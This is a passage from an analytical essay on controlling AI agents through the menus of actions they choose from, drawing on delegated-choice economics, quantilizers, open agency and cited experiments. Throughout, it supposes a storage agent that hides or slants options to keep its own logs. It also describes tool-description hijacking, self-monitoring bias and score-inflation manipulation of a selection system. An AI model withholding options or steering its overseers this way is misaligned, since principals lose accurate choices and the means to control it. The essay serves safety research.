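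The choices become informative if the AI never stops considering an option merely because the menu has grown. The AI has to consider an option that is alone on the menu, so under this condition it would also consider that option on every larger menu. Real models may not meet this condition, especially on long menus.

### Combining permitted actions

The shopping agents that Cherep and colleagues tested had a fixed list of nine actions, including clicking, filling in a field, scrolling and going to a web address. None of the nine is "buy" or "add to cart", but the agents could still fill a cart by clicking the right button. On a real site, a click could also accept a contract or start a monthly subscription. An evaluator that judged each action only by its name could not tell these clicks apart.

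Nobody could check every sequence of actions in advance. Nine actions make about 3.5 billion sequences of ten, not counting the different things an agent could click on. Developers can instead list larger actions described by their effects, such as "add this product to the cart". These are much easier to judge, but an agent limited to them can do only what the developers foresaw. Another possibility is to judge the result before it becomes final, for example by showing someone the cart before the agent pays. This works for shopping, where nothing much happens until payment, but not for an agent whose steps each take effect immediately.

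At the other extreme, a list fixed in advance could have a single entry, "run this code", which would hardly restrain the agent.

### How much capability does a closed list cost?

People who build agents often see a fixed list as a handicap. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) argue in *DynaSaur* that it restricts what an agent can plan and do, and that writing and programming all the entries takes a lot of human work. Their agent writes new actions when it needs them. Several experiments have found that agents do better with more freedom, but most of these experiments changed something other than the list.

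Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, wrote 82 tasks that typically required several tools, in areas like travel planning and finance. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of them when it called the tools by writing Python code, compared with 52.4% when it used JSON, a rigid format for structured data, and 53.7% when it used a fixed text format. But the model had the same hand-made tools in all three formats. Code let it repeat an action for every item in a list or pass one tool's result straight to another, so the experiment mostly measured the value of combining actions easily.

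A later comparison with newer models has the same limitation. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, had 14 models call the same functions in JSON or in code on 309 test items. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code. Three other OpenAI models fell by 20 to 27 points with code because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their scripts crashed. Small details like this can matter more than the list itself. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports that telling code-writing agents what form a tool's result will take changed success by up to 40 points for some but made no such difference for others.

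These results are fairly encouraging for fixed lists. If much of the benefit of code comes from combining the same tools more easily, a developer could keep a closed list of functions and let the agent combine them in code, with software that blocks everything else. The experiments did not restrict the code like this, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would remain. Letting the agent combine functions in code would also make the problem of combinations worse, since every script is a new combination.

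Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, come closer to testing the list itself. They compared an ordinary agent with one that could also write its own tools while it worked, using 500 software problems. With tool-making, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.4% of the problems instead of 70.6%, and three other models gained about three percentage points each. However, the ordinary agent wasn't limited to a closed list, because it had a command line that let it do almost anything on the machine. The tool-making agent was also reminded after every step to reflect on its progress, which could have helped by itself.

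In one case from that work, an agent fixing library software wrote a tool for reading MARC files, a format for catalogue records, because the tests used them. A general list of actions written in advance would probably omit this, because few developers would think to include it.

Some restrictions seem to have little effect on success. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared two coding agents with and without a restriction to a single tool for running code. The restriction changed the cost of the work and how the agents did it, but not how often they succeeded. Since that one tool can do most of what the others did, this suggests that the number of entries on the list matters less than what an agent can do with them. Tools may also add less than they appear to. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) looked at two agents that answer questions about images.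 Of the problems each agent solved with tools, 93.2% for one and 96.0% for the other were also solved in at least one setting without tools. That comparison somewhat favours working without tools, because a problem counted if it was solved in any of several settings.

Robots seem to benefit from more freedom, though the evidence is limited. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), all four agents tested succeeded more often overall with tools written in code, but they made only a few attempts at each task. The study also had no comparison in which agents improved only their instructions or memory.

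Closing the list would certainly change how current agents work. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program of its own in 84.8% of a set of computer tasks and later reused about a quarter of these programs. In one task, to find medical records among the files on a desktop, it wrote a tool that put all the images into one picture and read them together. These figures don't measure how many tasks the agent would have failed without such tools.

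None of these experiments isolates how much a closed list reduces performance. Researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model, using the same tasks and the same way of calling tools, with one version limited to the list and the other free to add to it. The limited version couldn't have a command line. This comparison may be difficult for some systems. *OpenSage* (2026), for example, did not evaluate its supplied tools and its tool-making separately, because each depends heavily on the other. My guess is that the reduction is probably small for routine work such as clearing storage and much larger for debugging unfamiliar software.

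### When every listed action is bad

A fixed list can also fail because circumstances change. Suppose the company's servers are almost full and the only files left to delete are evidence in a lawsuit. The agent has no room to archive anything, no budget for more storage, and nobody answering its questions. A rule that permits an option whenever nothing on the menu is better will still permit the least bad one. The AI in Kops and Tsakas's model also has to pick something from every menu, and the shopping agents could not choose "neither".

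The obvious remedy is a "do nothing" entry. It gives the agent a way out, and the developers can include it without foreseeing what will go wrong. But doing nothing isn't always safe, because the company's website may crash if the servers fill up. Doing nothing may also serve the agent's interests, since the agent would keep its logs.

Under the Borda rule, adding "do nothing" to the list can change which of the other options wins. Suppose, as before, that A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. If A's theory ranks doing nothing last and B's theory ranks it between B and A, then B wins by 1.4 to 1.2. Developers can avoid this by scoring only the other entries and having the agent act only if the winner beats doing nothing in a direct comparison. Replacing "do nothing" with "stop and report" would also help, because someone would then find out that the list has failed.

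### Who may change the list

Someone has to be able to amend the list, or the same failure will keep happening. The agent is a natural source of proposals because it is often the first to discover that something is missing. But an agent that proposes amendments is writing part of the menu again. It can propose the options it prefers and leave out those it would rather not have. For example, the storage agent might propose "compress old backups" but never "compress old logs". It also chooses how each proposal is worded and how specific it is.

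Some systems already let a model edit a list of tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one called KTCE, in which a language model revises a toolset over five rounds. The model removes tools with low rates of use and success, and proposes new ones for problems the toolset doesn't cover. The system runs each new tool before adding it, which checks that the tool works but not that an agent ought to have it. If a similar system managed the storage agent's list, the agent could remove an unwelcome entry just by not using it. But KTCE finishes all its editing before it receives any test problem, which is a good precaution because nobody can then tailor a change to the decision at hand.

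Changing a tool's description can matter as much as adding a tool. In *AT-AT* (2026), a model rewrites another agent's tools to help it succeed, and in one version of the experiment it can change only their descriptions. A model with other aims could use the same access to steer the agent. *Beyond Plain MCP* also mentions an attack called ToolHijacker, in which a planted tool description takes over an agent's choice of tools, so a new entry can affect choices among the old ones.

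The usual safeguard would be to let the agent propose amendments but require someone else to approve them. A competent approver can reject a dangerous entry, rewrite a slanted description, and refuse to list nine versions of the same thing. They can also insist that an entry like "use customer records" be split into one for customers who have consented and one for those who haven't. This would prevent much of the damage a bad proposal could do.

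Requiring approval for changes to the list doesn't help when the agent leaves out good proposals, because an approver can't approve something that nobody has suggested. If the agent makes ten harmless proposals that all suit it, the approver may be right to accept every one, and the list will still drift in the agent's favour. The approver also has to read the agent's case for each change, which gives the agent another chance to persuade someone.

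Combinations of actions also get harder to check as the list grows. Adding an eleventh action to a list of ten creates 21 new sequences of two actions and 331 new sequences of three. An action that is harmless by itself may be harmful in some of these sequences, and an approver who considers only the new action won't notice the harm.

Delaying amendments until after the current decision would stop the agent from asking for an option just when it needs one. But it would also leave the agent stuck when all its options are bad, perhaps in an emergency. An exception for emergencies would bring back some of the original problem, since the agent may be the one reporting the emergency. The approver has to decide how much freedom to give a proposer that knows more about the situation, a problem economists have modelled in some detail.

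## What do economic models say about limiting what a proposer may offer?

Economists call this problem *delegated choice*. A *proposer* knows which options exist and offers one or more of them to a *principal*, who sees only those. The two want different things, and the principal can't pay for good suggestions, so she announces in advance which offers she will accept. A university administration is the principal when a department proposes the people it wants to hire, and so is a legislature when its chair decides which bills come to a vote.

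This is a good model of a menu that leaves options out. The proposer can get its way without lying, by not mentioning the options it dislikes. It knows all its options, works out what the principal's rule implies, and offers whatever suits it best. An AI that deliberately withholds options fits that description fairly well. An AI with a trained bias may not respond to the rule at all, just as Howe and Carroll's model kept its bias despite written instructions. An AI that searched carelessly has no withheld options to reveal. If an AI evaluates its own menu, the developers have to be the principal, with a rule that the AI can't change.

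### Refusing some good options

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), the principal announces an *eligible set* of acceptable options, and the proposer carries out the one it likes best. The principal can check what the chosen option is worth to each of them, but never learns what else was available.

The idea came from merger policy. Suppose a competition authority wants the largest total benefit to firms and consumers. If it approves every merger with a positive total benefit, a firm with two possible mergers will propose the more profitable one, even if the other is better overall. If it approves only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm may have to propose the better one. But if the more profitable merger was the only one available, this stricter rule may block it even though its total benefit is positive.

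In the working version of their paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) prove that the principal should refuse some options that would benefit her, as long as the proposer sometimes has more than one option. She loses almost nothing by refusing an option that barely benefits her, and the proposer may then propose one that benefits her much more. She should also be stricter about options that benefit the proposer more, because the proposer would pass over more alternatives to get them.

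In one example, each option is worth between 0 and 1 to the proposer and between −1 and 1 to the principal. The two values are independent, and every value in each range is equally likely. The number of options varies randomly around an average of *m*. If the principal cares only about her own payoff, she should accept an option worth *u* to the proposer only if it is worth at least *mu*/(4 + *mu*) to her.

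| Average number of options | Least she should accept if the proposer gains 0.5 | Least she should accept if the proposer gains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

So an AI that can think of fifty options should face a much higher bar than one that can think of two.

An eligible set also removes the advantage that the Borda rule gave to listing near-duplicates, because the principal judges each option by itself. Armstrong and Vickers discuss fabricated options under a more ambitious scheme, in which a principal who knows that there are exactly two options demands to see both and takes her favourite. A firm with one possible merger could then invent a slightly worse version to make up the number. It would gain nothing by doing this under an eligible set.

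If the proposer has to work to find options, a stricter standard also makes it search less. The principal may then do best to accept some options that are bad for her, to keep the proposer searching.

### How much the principal loses

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) compares delegating a search with searching for oneself. The proposer draws *n* options independently from a distribution that the principal knows, and offers her one. She accepts it if its value to her meets a threshold she set beforehand. With a suitable threshold, she gets on average at least half of what she would get by examining the same *n* options herself and taking the best. This holds however badly their interests conflict, and she doesn't need to know what the proposer gains.

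The half comes from setting the bar so that the best of the *n* options clears it half the time. Whenever any option clears the bar, she gets at least the value of the bar. For any option above the bar, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others clears it, in which case the proposer has to offer that one. So on average she gets at least half the bar, plus at least half the amount by which the best option exceeds it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg derive their result from *prophet inequalities*, which are theorems about someone who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each.

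The loss is often smaller than half. If there are two options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the principal, and the proposer always prefers the one worse for her, she gets an average of 0.33 with no bar and 0.54 with a bar of 0.5. She would get 0.67 by choosing for herself. When the two parties' values are independent and ties don't occur, the guarantee rises from half to about 63%. It rises to 74.5% if she can also see what the offered option is worth to the proposer.

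The principal must know the distribution, though. In their reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note that with a single proposer, no rule that ignores the distribution can guarantee her any fixed share. She must also know how many options the proposer examined. Her guarantee is measured against only those options, so the bar limits the damage from withholding options but not from poor search. If the storage agent considered three bad ideas, the company's guarantee is half the value of the best one.

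Kleinberg and Kleinberg also have a version that resembles a fixed action set. Everyone knows the list of options but must pay to find out which are feasible. For example, the storage agent might report that archiving is impossible, and the company can't see whether it checked. The principal can again secure half of what she would get by investigating for herself, but her rule for accepting options must now depend on how likely each was to be feasible and what it cost to investigate.

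All these results assume that the principal can check what an option is worth before she accepts it. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) drop that assumption, so she can only allow or forbid each option outright. Each option has a value that both parties care about but only the proposer can see, plus a known bias, the extra amount the proposer gains from it. A health service, for example, may not know which treatment will work, but it knows that a doctor who receives a share of the costs will favour expensive ones. It can set a price cap, which forbids every option whose bias is above a limit. If the values are independent, the best such limit gives the principal at least a third of what the best possible menu would.

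Even the best possible menu may be bad. For example, a principal may face ten options, each with a 10% chance of being worth about 1 and otherwise worth nothing. If the proposer's biases outweigh any difference in value, it will always pick the permitted option with the largest bias, so the principal gets about 0.1 on average from any menu. She would average about 0.65 by choosing for herself, and the gap widens as the number of options grows. The guarantee of a third also fails if the proposer can always fall back on an action of uncertain value that the principal can't forbid. For an AI agent, stalling may be such an action.

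A list of permitted commands is this weaker kind of menu. Developers are much better off if they can also check a command's result against a set standard before it takes effect.

### Making it pay to reveal the menu

Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, ask what the principal should do if she has no idea which options are likely. They define her *regret* as the value to her of the best available option minus what she gets, and look for the rule that minimizes the worst possible regret.

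Their main example fits the storage agent well. Suppose buying more storage is worth 1 to the agent, which gets to keep its logs, and 1/2 to the company, which has to pay. Deleting the logs is worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the company. Sometimes both options are possible, and sometimes a legal order protects the logs, so the company can only buy storage. Only the agent knows which is the case. If the company does neither, it and the agent both get 0.

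If the company always accepts an offer to buy storage, the agent never mentions deletion, and the company loses 1/2 whenever deletion was possible. If it always refuses, it loses 1/2 whenever buying was the only option. Any fixed accept-or-reject rule therefore risks a loss of at least 1/2.

Asking for the whole menu doesn't help by itself. The company can choose deletion when the agent lists both options only if it would refuse the purchase when listed alone. Otherwise, the agent would list only the purchase. Randomising doesn't help by itself either. If the agent can make only one offer, it gains nothing by offering deletion, so it will offer the purchase as long as that has any chance of success.

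The company can do better by combining the two. It lets the agent list as many options as it likes and announces this rule:

- If the agent lists only the purchase, the company buys storage with probability 1/2 and otherwise does nothing.
- If the agent lists both, the company picks one of them with a fair coin.

| What is possible | What the agent lists | Agent's average payoff | Company's average payoff | Company's loss |
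|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | Purchase | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both | Purchase | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Both | Both | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The agent has an even chance of getting its purchase whether or not it mentions deleting the logs, so it gains nothing by hiding that option. But the company gains a lot from disclosure, because when the coin goes against the purchase, it can delete the logs instead of doing nothing. This reduces its worst loss from 1/2 to 1/4.

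However, the agent is only indifferent between disclosing the option and hiding it, so it might still hide it. Guo and Shmaya therefore make the chance of success slightly lower for shorter lists. The agent then strictly prefers to disclose, but it also has a small reason to pad its list.

The company has to refuse some lone offers for this to work. If it accepts a lone purchase with probability *p*, it loses (1 − *p*)/2 on average when buying was the only possibility. To make disclosure worthwhile, it must also buy with probability at least *p* when the agent lists both options, for an average loss of at least *p*/2. The larger of these losses is smallest when *p* is 1/2. If *p* were 1, the agent could get everything it wanted by hiding deletion, and the company could offer nothing better for disclosing it. The refusals are wasteful because, when *p* is 1/2, the company does nothing in half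 the cases where only buying would help.

Guo and Shmaya prove that when options can be worth anything from 0 to 1 to each side, no rule can guarantee a worst loss below 1/4, and they give a general rule that achieves this limit. The company always accepts a lone offer worth at least 3/4 to it. It accepts a lone offer worth a smaller amount *v* with probability 0.25/(1 − *v*), which is one half for the purchase and one third for an offer worth 1/4. If the agent lists several options, the company chooses the lottery that is best for itself while giving the agent the highest average payoff the agent could have got by offering one of them alone. The agent therefore gains nothing by listing nine versions of the purchase instead of only the most promising one.

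Two offers are enough to keep the worst-case loss at 1/4: the option the agent would have offered alone and the one the company would like best. This is much easier to ask of an AI than a complete menu, though longer lists sometimes give the company a better result.

### Keeping to the rule

This depends on the company doing what it said it would. If it instead takes the best option on every menu, the agent will list only the storage purchase and get it. The company may be tempted to do so because, once the menu has arrived, refusing the only offer looks pointless, and so does buying storage when deletion is on the list.

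An evaluator that permits an option whenever nothing on the menu is better will always permit an option that is alone on the menu. It can't follow Guo and Shmaya's rule unless it judges the whole rule instead of each choice separately. If it judged each choice, it would forbid buying storage when deletion is on the menu, even though the chance of a purchase persuaded the agent to list deletion.

Guo and Shmaya show that an evaluator who can refuse every option, but can't choose a worse option over a better one, does no better than if the proposer could make only one offer. In the storage example, the worst loss then returns to 1/2.

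Developers may find it easier to commit to a rule than a manager would, since they can put the coin toss in software that the agent can't alter. A company can tolerate the resulting random refusals when buying storage, but they would be hard to defend if the agent had found the only way to stop an outage at a hospital.

Companies can get a similar effect without randomising. Guo and Shmaya discuss an example from a 1986 survey of manufacturers, in which an employee wants to cut the energy used by a heater. Division headquarters can approve a small project, but a larger one must go to a corporate committee and needs enthusiastic support from several managers, who care more about new markets than about cutting costs. The employee proposes the small project. The stricter approval process lowers the chance of approval for larger projects, which employees may favour for their own reasons. Employees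 can also see how earlier proposals fared, so they have reason to believe larger projects really are harder to get approved.

### Knowing what the proposer wants

In the example, deleting the logs is no worse for the agent than doing nothing. If the agent instead loses 0.2 from deletion, it gets an average of 0.4 by listing both options and 0.5 by listing only the purchase, so it will hide deletion. The company could restore the incentive to list both by accepting lone purchases about 45% of the time and buying storage about 55% of the time when the agent lists both. The company's worst loss would rise only from 0.25 to 0.27. But it would have to know that the agent loses 0.2, and if the agent would give up almost anything to keep its logs, the worst loss goes back towards 1/2.

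Developers can't easily measure what an AI gains from an option. Asking it may help a little, since in experiments by Betley and colleagues, GPT-5.5's stated liking for an activity predicted how often it chose that activity. But an agent that could benefit from being misjudged would have a reason to misstate its preferences. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's bar avoids this problem because it depends on what an option is worth to the principal, not to the agent. To set the bar, she also needs to know the distribution of values and the number of options examined. Developers may find these easier to estimate for routine tasks than an AI's preferences.

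### Believing what the proposer says

The principal also has to know what the offered options are worth to her. In *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) show that if the proposer can say anything about the options' values, the principal can only fix a set of options and let the proposer choose its favourite. When all the options look alike to her beforehand, this is no better on average than picking one at random.

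The decision-maker can do better if the proposer can understate an option's value to her but can't overstate it. With two options, she should always allow one and allow the other only if its reported value reaches a cutoff. The proposer then gets its favourite among the allowed options. If the options' values to the two parties are independent, the best cutoff is an option's average value to her. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule raises her average payoff from 0.5 to about 0.56. She would average 0.67 if she knew both values and chose for herself.

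Goel and Hann-Caruthers suggest that asking for evidence could prevent overstatement. In their example, a committee hiring a programmer can hide a candidate's certificates but can't forge them. Hiding a certificate makes the candidate look worse, but when the storage agent omits "cannot be undone" from its description of deleting backups, the option looks better. Evidence prevents this kind of overstatement only if the evaluator assumes the worst about anything the evidence doesn't cover, for example by treating every deletion as permanent until the agent shows otherwise.

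### Paying to inspect the options

The principal could check the options herself, if she can afford to. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a proposer that may lie about values and a principal who can pay to learn any option's value.

Even a dishonest proposer can save the decision-maker a lot of inspection. Suppose there are 100 options, each with a 1% chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worth nothing, and inspecting an option costs 1. Inspecting options one at a time gains her nothing on average, because each inspection costs 1 and has a 1% chance of finding 100. The best she can do alone is pick one blindly, which is worth 1 on average. If she instead lets the proposer name one option and accepts it only if it passes inspection, the proposer has to name a good one to get anything. There is a 63% chance that at least one option is good,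 so she averages about 63 after paying for the inspection.

When inspection costs more than the options are worth, the decision-maker does better to ignore the proposer and take the option with the highest expected value than to inspect every proposal. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that the better of these two policies gives her at least a third of what the best possible policy would, provided that consulting the proposer is free. If every inspection costs the same, she gets at least half.

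These guarantees assume that the principal has the full list of options but not their values. She can therefore inspect options instead of trusting the proposer's descriptions, but inspection won't reveal an option she has never heard of. Inspection suits a fixed action set, where the developers know every action and the agent's main advantage is knowing how each would turn out.

### Several proposers

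A principal with more than one proposer can make them compete. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) models proposers who each have their own options and gain only if the principal picks their offer. The principal takes the best offer she receives, without setting a minimum standard or knowing the distribution the options are drawn from.

If the proposers know one another's options, she always gets at least the value of the best option held by the second-best proposer. Suppose one proposer has options worth 0.9 and 0.6 to her and prefers the one worth 0.6, while its rival has one worth 0.7. An offer of 0.6 could lose to the rival, so the first proposer has to offer 0.9. If its second option were worth 0.75 instead, it could offer that and win, and she would still get more than 0.7.

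This is a big improvement on having a single proposer, when she could guarantee nothing without knowing the distribution. If the proposers are equally capable and options are worth between 0 and 1, her average shortfall from the best option anyone holds is at most 0.5 with two proposers, and this maximum falls towards 0.37 as more join. The shortfall is less than 0.1 when two proposers each have ten options, all equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. She can save effort by examining only some of the offers, though the guarantee weakens as she examines fewer.

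Competition does little to protect the principal if one proposer is much better than the rest. When all the good options belong to one proposer, it can offer its own favourite without risking a loss, and the principal may lose nearly everything she could have gained. Competition can also fail among equally able proposers if they can't see one another's options and their interests strongly oppose hers. Each may then offer the option it likes most, which is the worst for her, because it prefers a small chance of winning with that option to a good chance of winning with another.

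A principal who knows the distribution can do better. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work by Bechtel and Dughmi in which the proposers have similar sets of options but can't see one another's. As the number of proposers grows, the principal's payoff approaches what she would get by choosing from all the options herself.

Running several copies of the same AI seems to meet some of these conditions, since the copies would be equally capable and could probably predict one another's offers. But in the models, a proposer gains nothing when a rival's offer wins. If every copy of the storage agent wants the logs kept, each benefits when the company buys storage, whichever copy proposed it, so none has a reason to offer deletion, however many copies there are.

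## What changes when the AI that evaluates options no longer writes them?

The company could have a different system write the storage agent's menu. If the agent were biased towards keeping the logs, it could no longer leave their deletion off the list, split the alternatives or choose the wording. But it could still misjudge the options, and the system that writes the menu would gain the powers the agent lost.

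### Proposers, critics and workers

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, suggests organising advanced AI this way in general. People often imagine a single agent that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts. Drexler proposes an *open agency* instead, in which different systems do different jobs and pass written plans to one another:

1. People describe a goal and set a budget and a schedule.
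2. Several generative models (systems that produce text or other material on request) write many different plans, most of which nobody will use.
3. Other systems compare and criticise the plans to help select one.
4. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps.
5. Separate monitors check the results and guide changes to the plan.

Drexler has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. He sees no problem with letting one agent drive a car or play a board game. The storage agent falls somewhere in between. Using several models for each of its small choices would be slow and expensive, so the company would probably save the full procedure for decisions like deleting customer data.

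In an open agency, the AI that writes a plan need not have a stake in which plan is chosen, since it takes its goal from the prompt and never acts. Plans must also be written down, and Drexler suggests that poorly explained ones are good candidates for rejection. This makes it harder to hide a bad step inside a plan, but critics comparing the plans may never think of an option that is missing from all of them. Adding more AIs to write plans helps only if they don't all overlook the same options.

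There is good evidence that models judge their own work too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as a code change or an email that leaked confidential documents. The same action appeared either as the model's own work in the conversation or in a new conversation, where a user presented it. When an action appeared as their own, the models tended to rate it as safer and more correct, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.

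The ratings also became less informative. When the model rated code in a new conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working piece above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the work, and telling it "you wrote this" had little effect. Developers usually test monitors on examples that someone else wrote, so they may overestimate how well a model will monitor itself.

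The remedy can be as simple as starting a new conversation, because the same model judged better in one. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. A new conversation also doesn't restore an option that the menu's author left out.

### Letting the evaluators add options

Newberry and Ord let their evaluators fill such gaps. The delegates in their imagined parliament can trade votes, agree on a compromise or introduce a new option before they vote.

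In an example from Newberry and Ord, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Only ten of the 100 delegates in her parliament represent a theory that objects to both other dishes. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win anyway, because no delegate strongly objects to it. If the waiter had forgotten to mention the curry, those ten delegates would have had a reason to ask for it.

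The voting rule gives the other delegates a reason to consider new proposals. Each delegate has one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose 60 delegates favour A, which is worth 10 to their theory and 1 to the other. The remaining 40 favour B, for which the values are reversed. If all the delegates vote for their favourites, the majority can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 and the minority 4.6. Now someone proposes C, which is worth 7 to both theories. Both groups do better if everyone votes for C. If the option with the most votes always won, the majority would choose A.

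A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody wants. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome. The option with the most votes then wins. They can stipulate that the delegates never find out that there is no lottery, because the delegates are imaginary. If developers used AI models as delegates, the models might work it out, and the majority would then no longer have a reason to compromise.

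This deception also creates a new way to manipulate the result through the choice of options. Suppose 60 delegates favour B, 40 favour A, and the generator lists two equally good versions of B. In a real lottery, it wouldn't matter how B's supporters divided their votes, since the two versions' chances would still add up to 60%. But if the option with the most votes wins and B's supporters split evenly, A wins with 40 votes to 30 for each version of B. B's supporters could prevent this by agreeing on one version, but they have no reason to do so if they expect a lottery. Listing extra versions of an option can therefore hurt it here, whereas it helps under the Borda rule.

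Delegates also need to know which actions are possible. A delegate for a theory that values accountability might want to free up space while keeping a record of what the agent did, but it can propose compressing the logs only if it knows that logs can be compressed. If the storage agent plays all the delegates itself, it is writing the menu again, although it now has to argue for each theory in turn.

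### A fixed program that supplies the options

At the opposite extreme, an evaluator could have no say over what goes on the list. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, describe a system of this kind that they built at the Spanish bank Grupo Santander. The AI neither writes the options nor makes the final choice:

1. A fixed program takes candidates from a pool, deliberately including more than it needs. The program has no goals, doesn't learn, and ignores the AI.
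2. The AI scores each candidate for usefulness, risk and stability, and writes reasons for and against it.
3. Another fixed program removes candidates that break a rule or score too low, limits how widely the scores can vary, and keeps a mix of types. It then holds a weighted lottery among the rest, using a random number that the AI can't see until it has finished scoring.
4. A final check blocks any option that lacks required information or has reasons on only one side. It also shuffles the order.

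If problems keep occurring, the system stops and waits for a person to review it.

The researchers tested this on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and quarterly business reviews. The options were AI agents for finance, each with figures for things like risk and speed. Besides the full system, they set up 12 variants, most of which removed, weakened or tightened one safeguard. They tried five types of manipulation on the system and counted an attempt as successful if it biased what the system put forward without triggering a block.

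Manipulation succeeded in 45.3% of attempts with every safeguard on. The table shows each type's success rate, averaged over the full system and the variants with reported results.

| Type of manipulation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Inflating scores | 83.3% |
| Bunching scores near the minimum | 74.8% |
| Probing the lottery | 34.4% |
| Slanting the reasons | 30.0% |
| Influencing the order | 0% |

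Inflating scores seems to have worked in every run that produced output, since the other 16.7% of runs were blocked or empty. So the AI still had a lot of influence through its scores when it no longer wrote the options. With all the safeguards on, the most favoured candidate reached the final list more than 81% of the time on average, although the small pool may explain much of that.

Most of the individual safeguards made little difference. Dropping the requirement for a mix of types raised the success rate from 45.3% to 57.3%, but no other single change raised it by more than about four points. Showing the AI the lottery's random number did not change the overall rate. There were few runs of each combination and no confidence intervals, so the small differences may be noise.

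Two stricter settings reduced successful manipulation to zero, but only because they blocked all output. One required a score of at least 0.95 for risk, and the other added model version to the information required about each candidate.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz say in their abstract that the design limits the AI's influence compared with conventional systems, which rank options by a single score. But they did not run a conventional system, so the 45.3% might be much better than such a system's result or no better.

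They also never tested omission, because they assumed the design rules it out. The AI can't delete a candidate from the list, but the full system removes any candidate that scores below 0.3 on one of the three measures, and the AI sets the scores. A storage agent in this position could give log deletion a very low stability score, and the option would disappear before anyone saw it.

The pool itself is a fixed action set, so the program can't find an option that nobody put there.

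### Choosing from what a trusted person might do

Another way to supply options is to copy someone trustworthy and then pick from the better part of what they might do. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a design of this kind called the *quantilizer*, by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher. The design addresses the danger that an AI will find an action that scores highly but has terrible effects the score leaves out. MIRI's example is an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

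A quantilizer starts from a *trusted distribution*, which gives the probability that, for example, a careful administrator would choose each action. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If *q* is 0.1, each action it keeps becomes ten times as likely as before, and it never picks the others.

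In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/*q* times that distribution's expected harm, even if the score doesn't account for harm.

Suppose the administrator does something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, and the scores of the administrator's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| *q* | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
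|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 100 |

Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the average score by only 0.045 and makes the possible risk ten times higher, which looks like a bad trade-off in general but a better one if the company needs a rare, brilliant idea. If the administrator would have that idea once in 1,000 decisions and it gets the top score, the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time when *q* is 0.1 and 10% of the time when *q* is 0.01. But a rare disaster that happens to score well also becomes ten times more likely.

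As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that if no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, quantilizing gives the highest expected score of any rule. It does this by raising the probability of the top-scoring actions as far as the limit allows, until the probabilities add up to 1.

A similar limit applies even when the evaluator is hostile. Suppose it has to pick one of ten options drawn from the trusted distribution. The chance that the list includes a disastrous option is at most 1 in 1,000, so an evaluator that wanted a disaster could cause one no more often than that. This is probably the best argument for not letting the evaluator write the options.

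Quantilizers also largely avoid the problem of split options. If someone lists nine versions of deleting backups, those versions share the probability that the administrator would delete backups. The probabilities serve the same purpose as the sizes MacAskill wanted to assign to options, and developers can estimate them from administrators' past actions instead of relying on intuition.

But the guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. You can safely take one at random without trusting any particular apple, but you do have to trust the heap, and the essay asks where trusted distributions would come from. A company could train a model to imitate its administrators, but the model would have few examples of rare emergencies to learn from. If it proposes a disaster once in 100 decisions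 instead of once in 10,000, the limit at *q* = 0.1 rises to one in ten.

A quantilizer can also make common harms more frequent. Suppose administrators usually warn their colleagues before deleting files but skip the warning 10% of the time. If skipping it saves time and the score rewards speed, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could skip it every time. The guarantee allows this, since ten times 10% is 100%.

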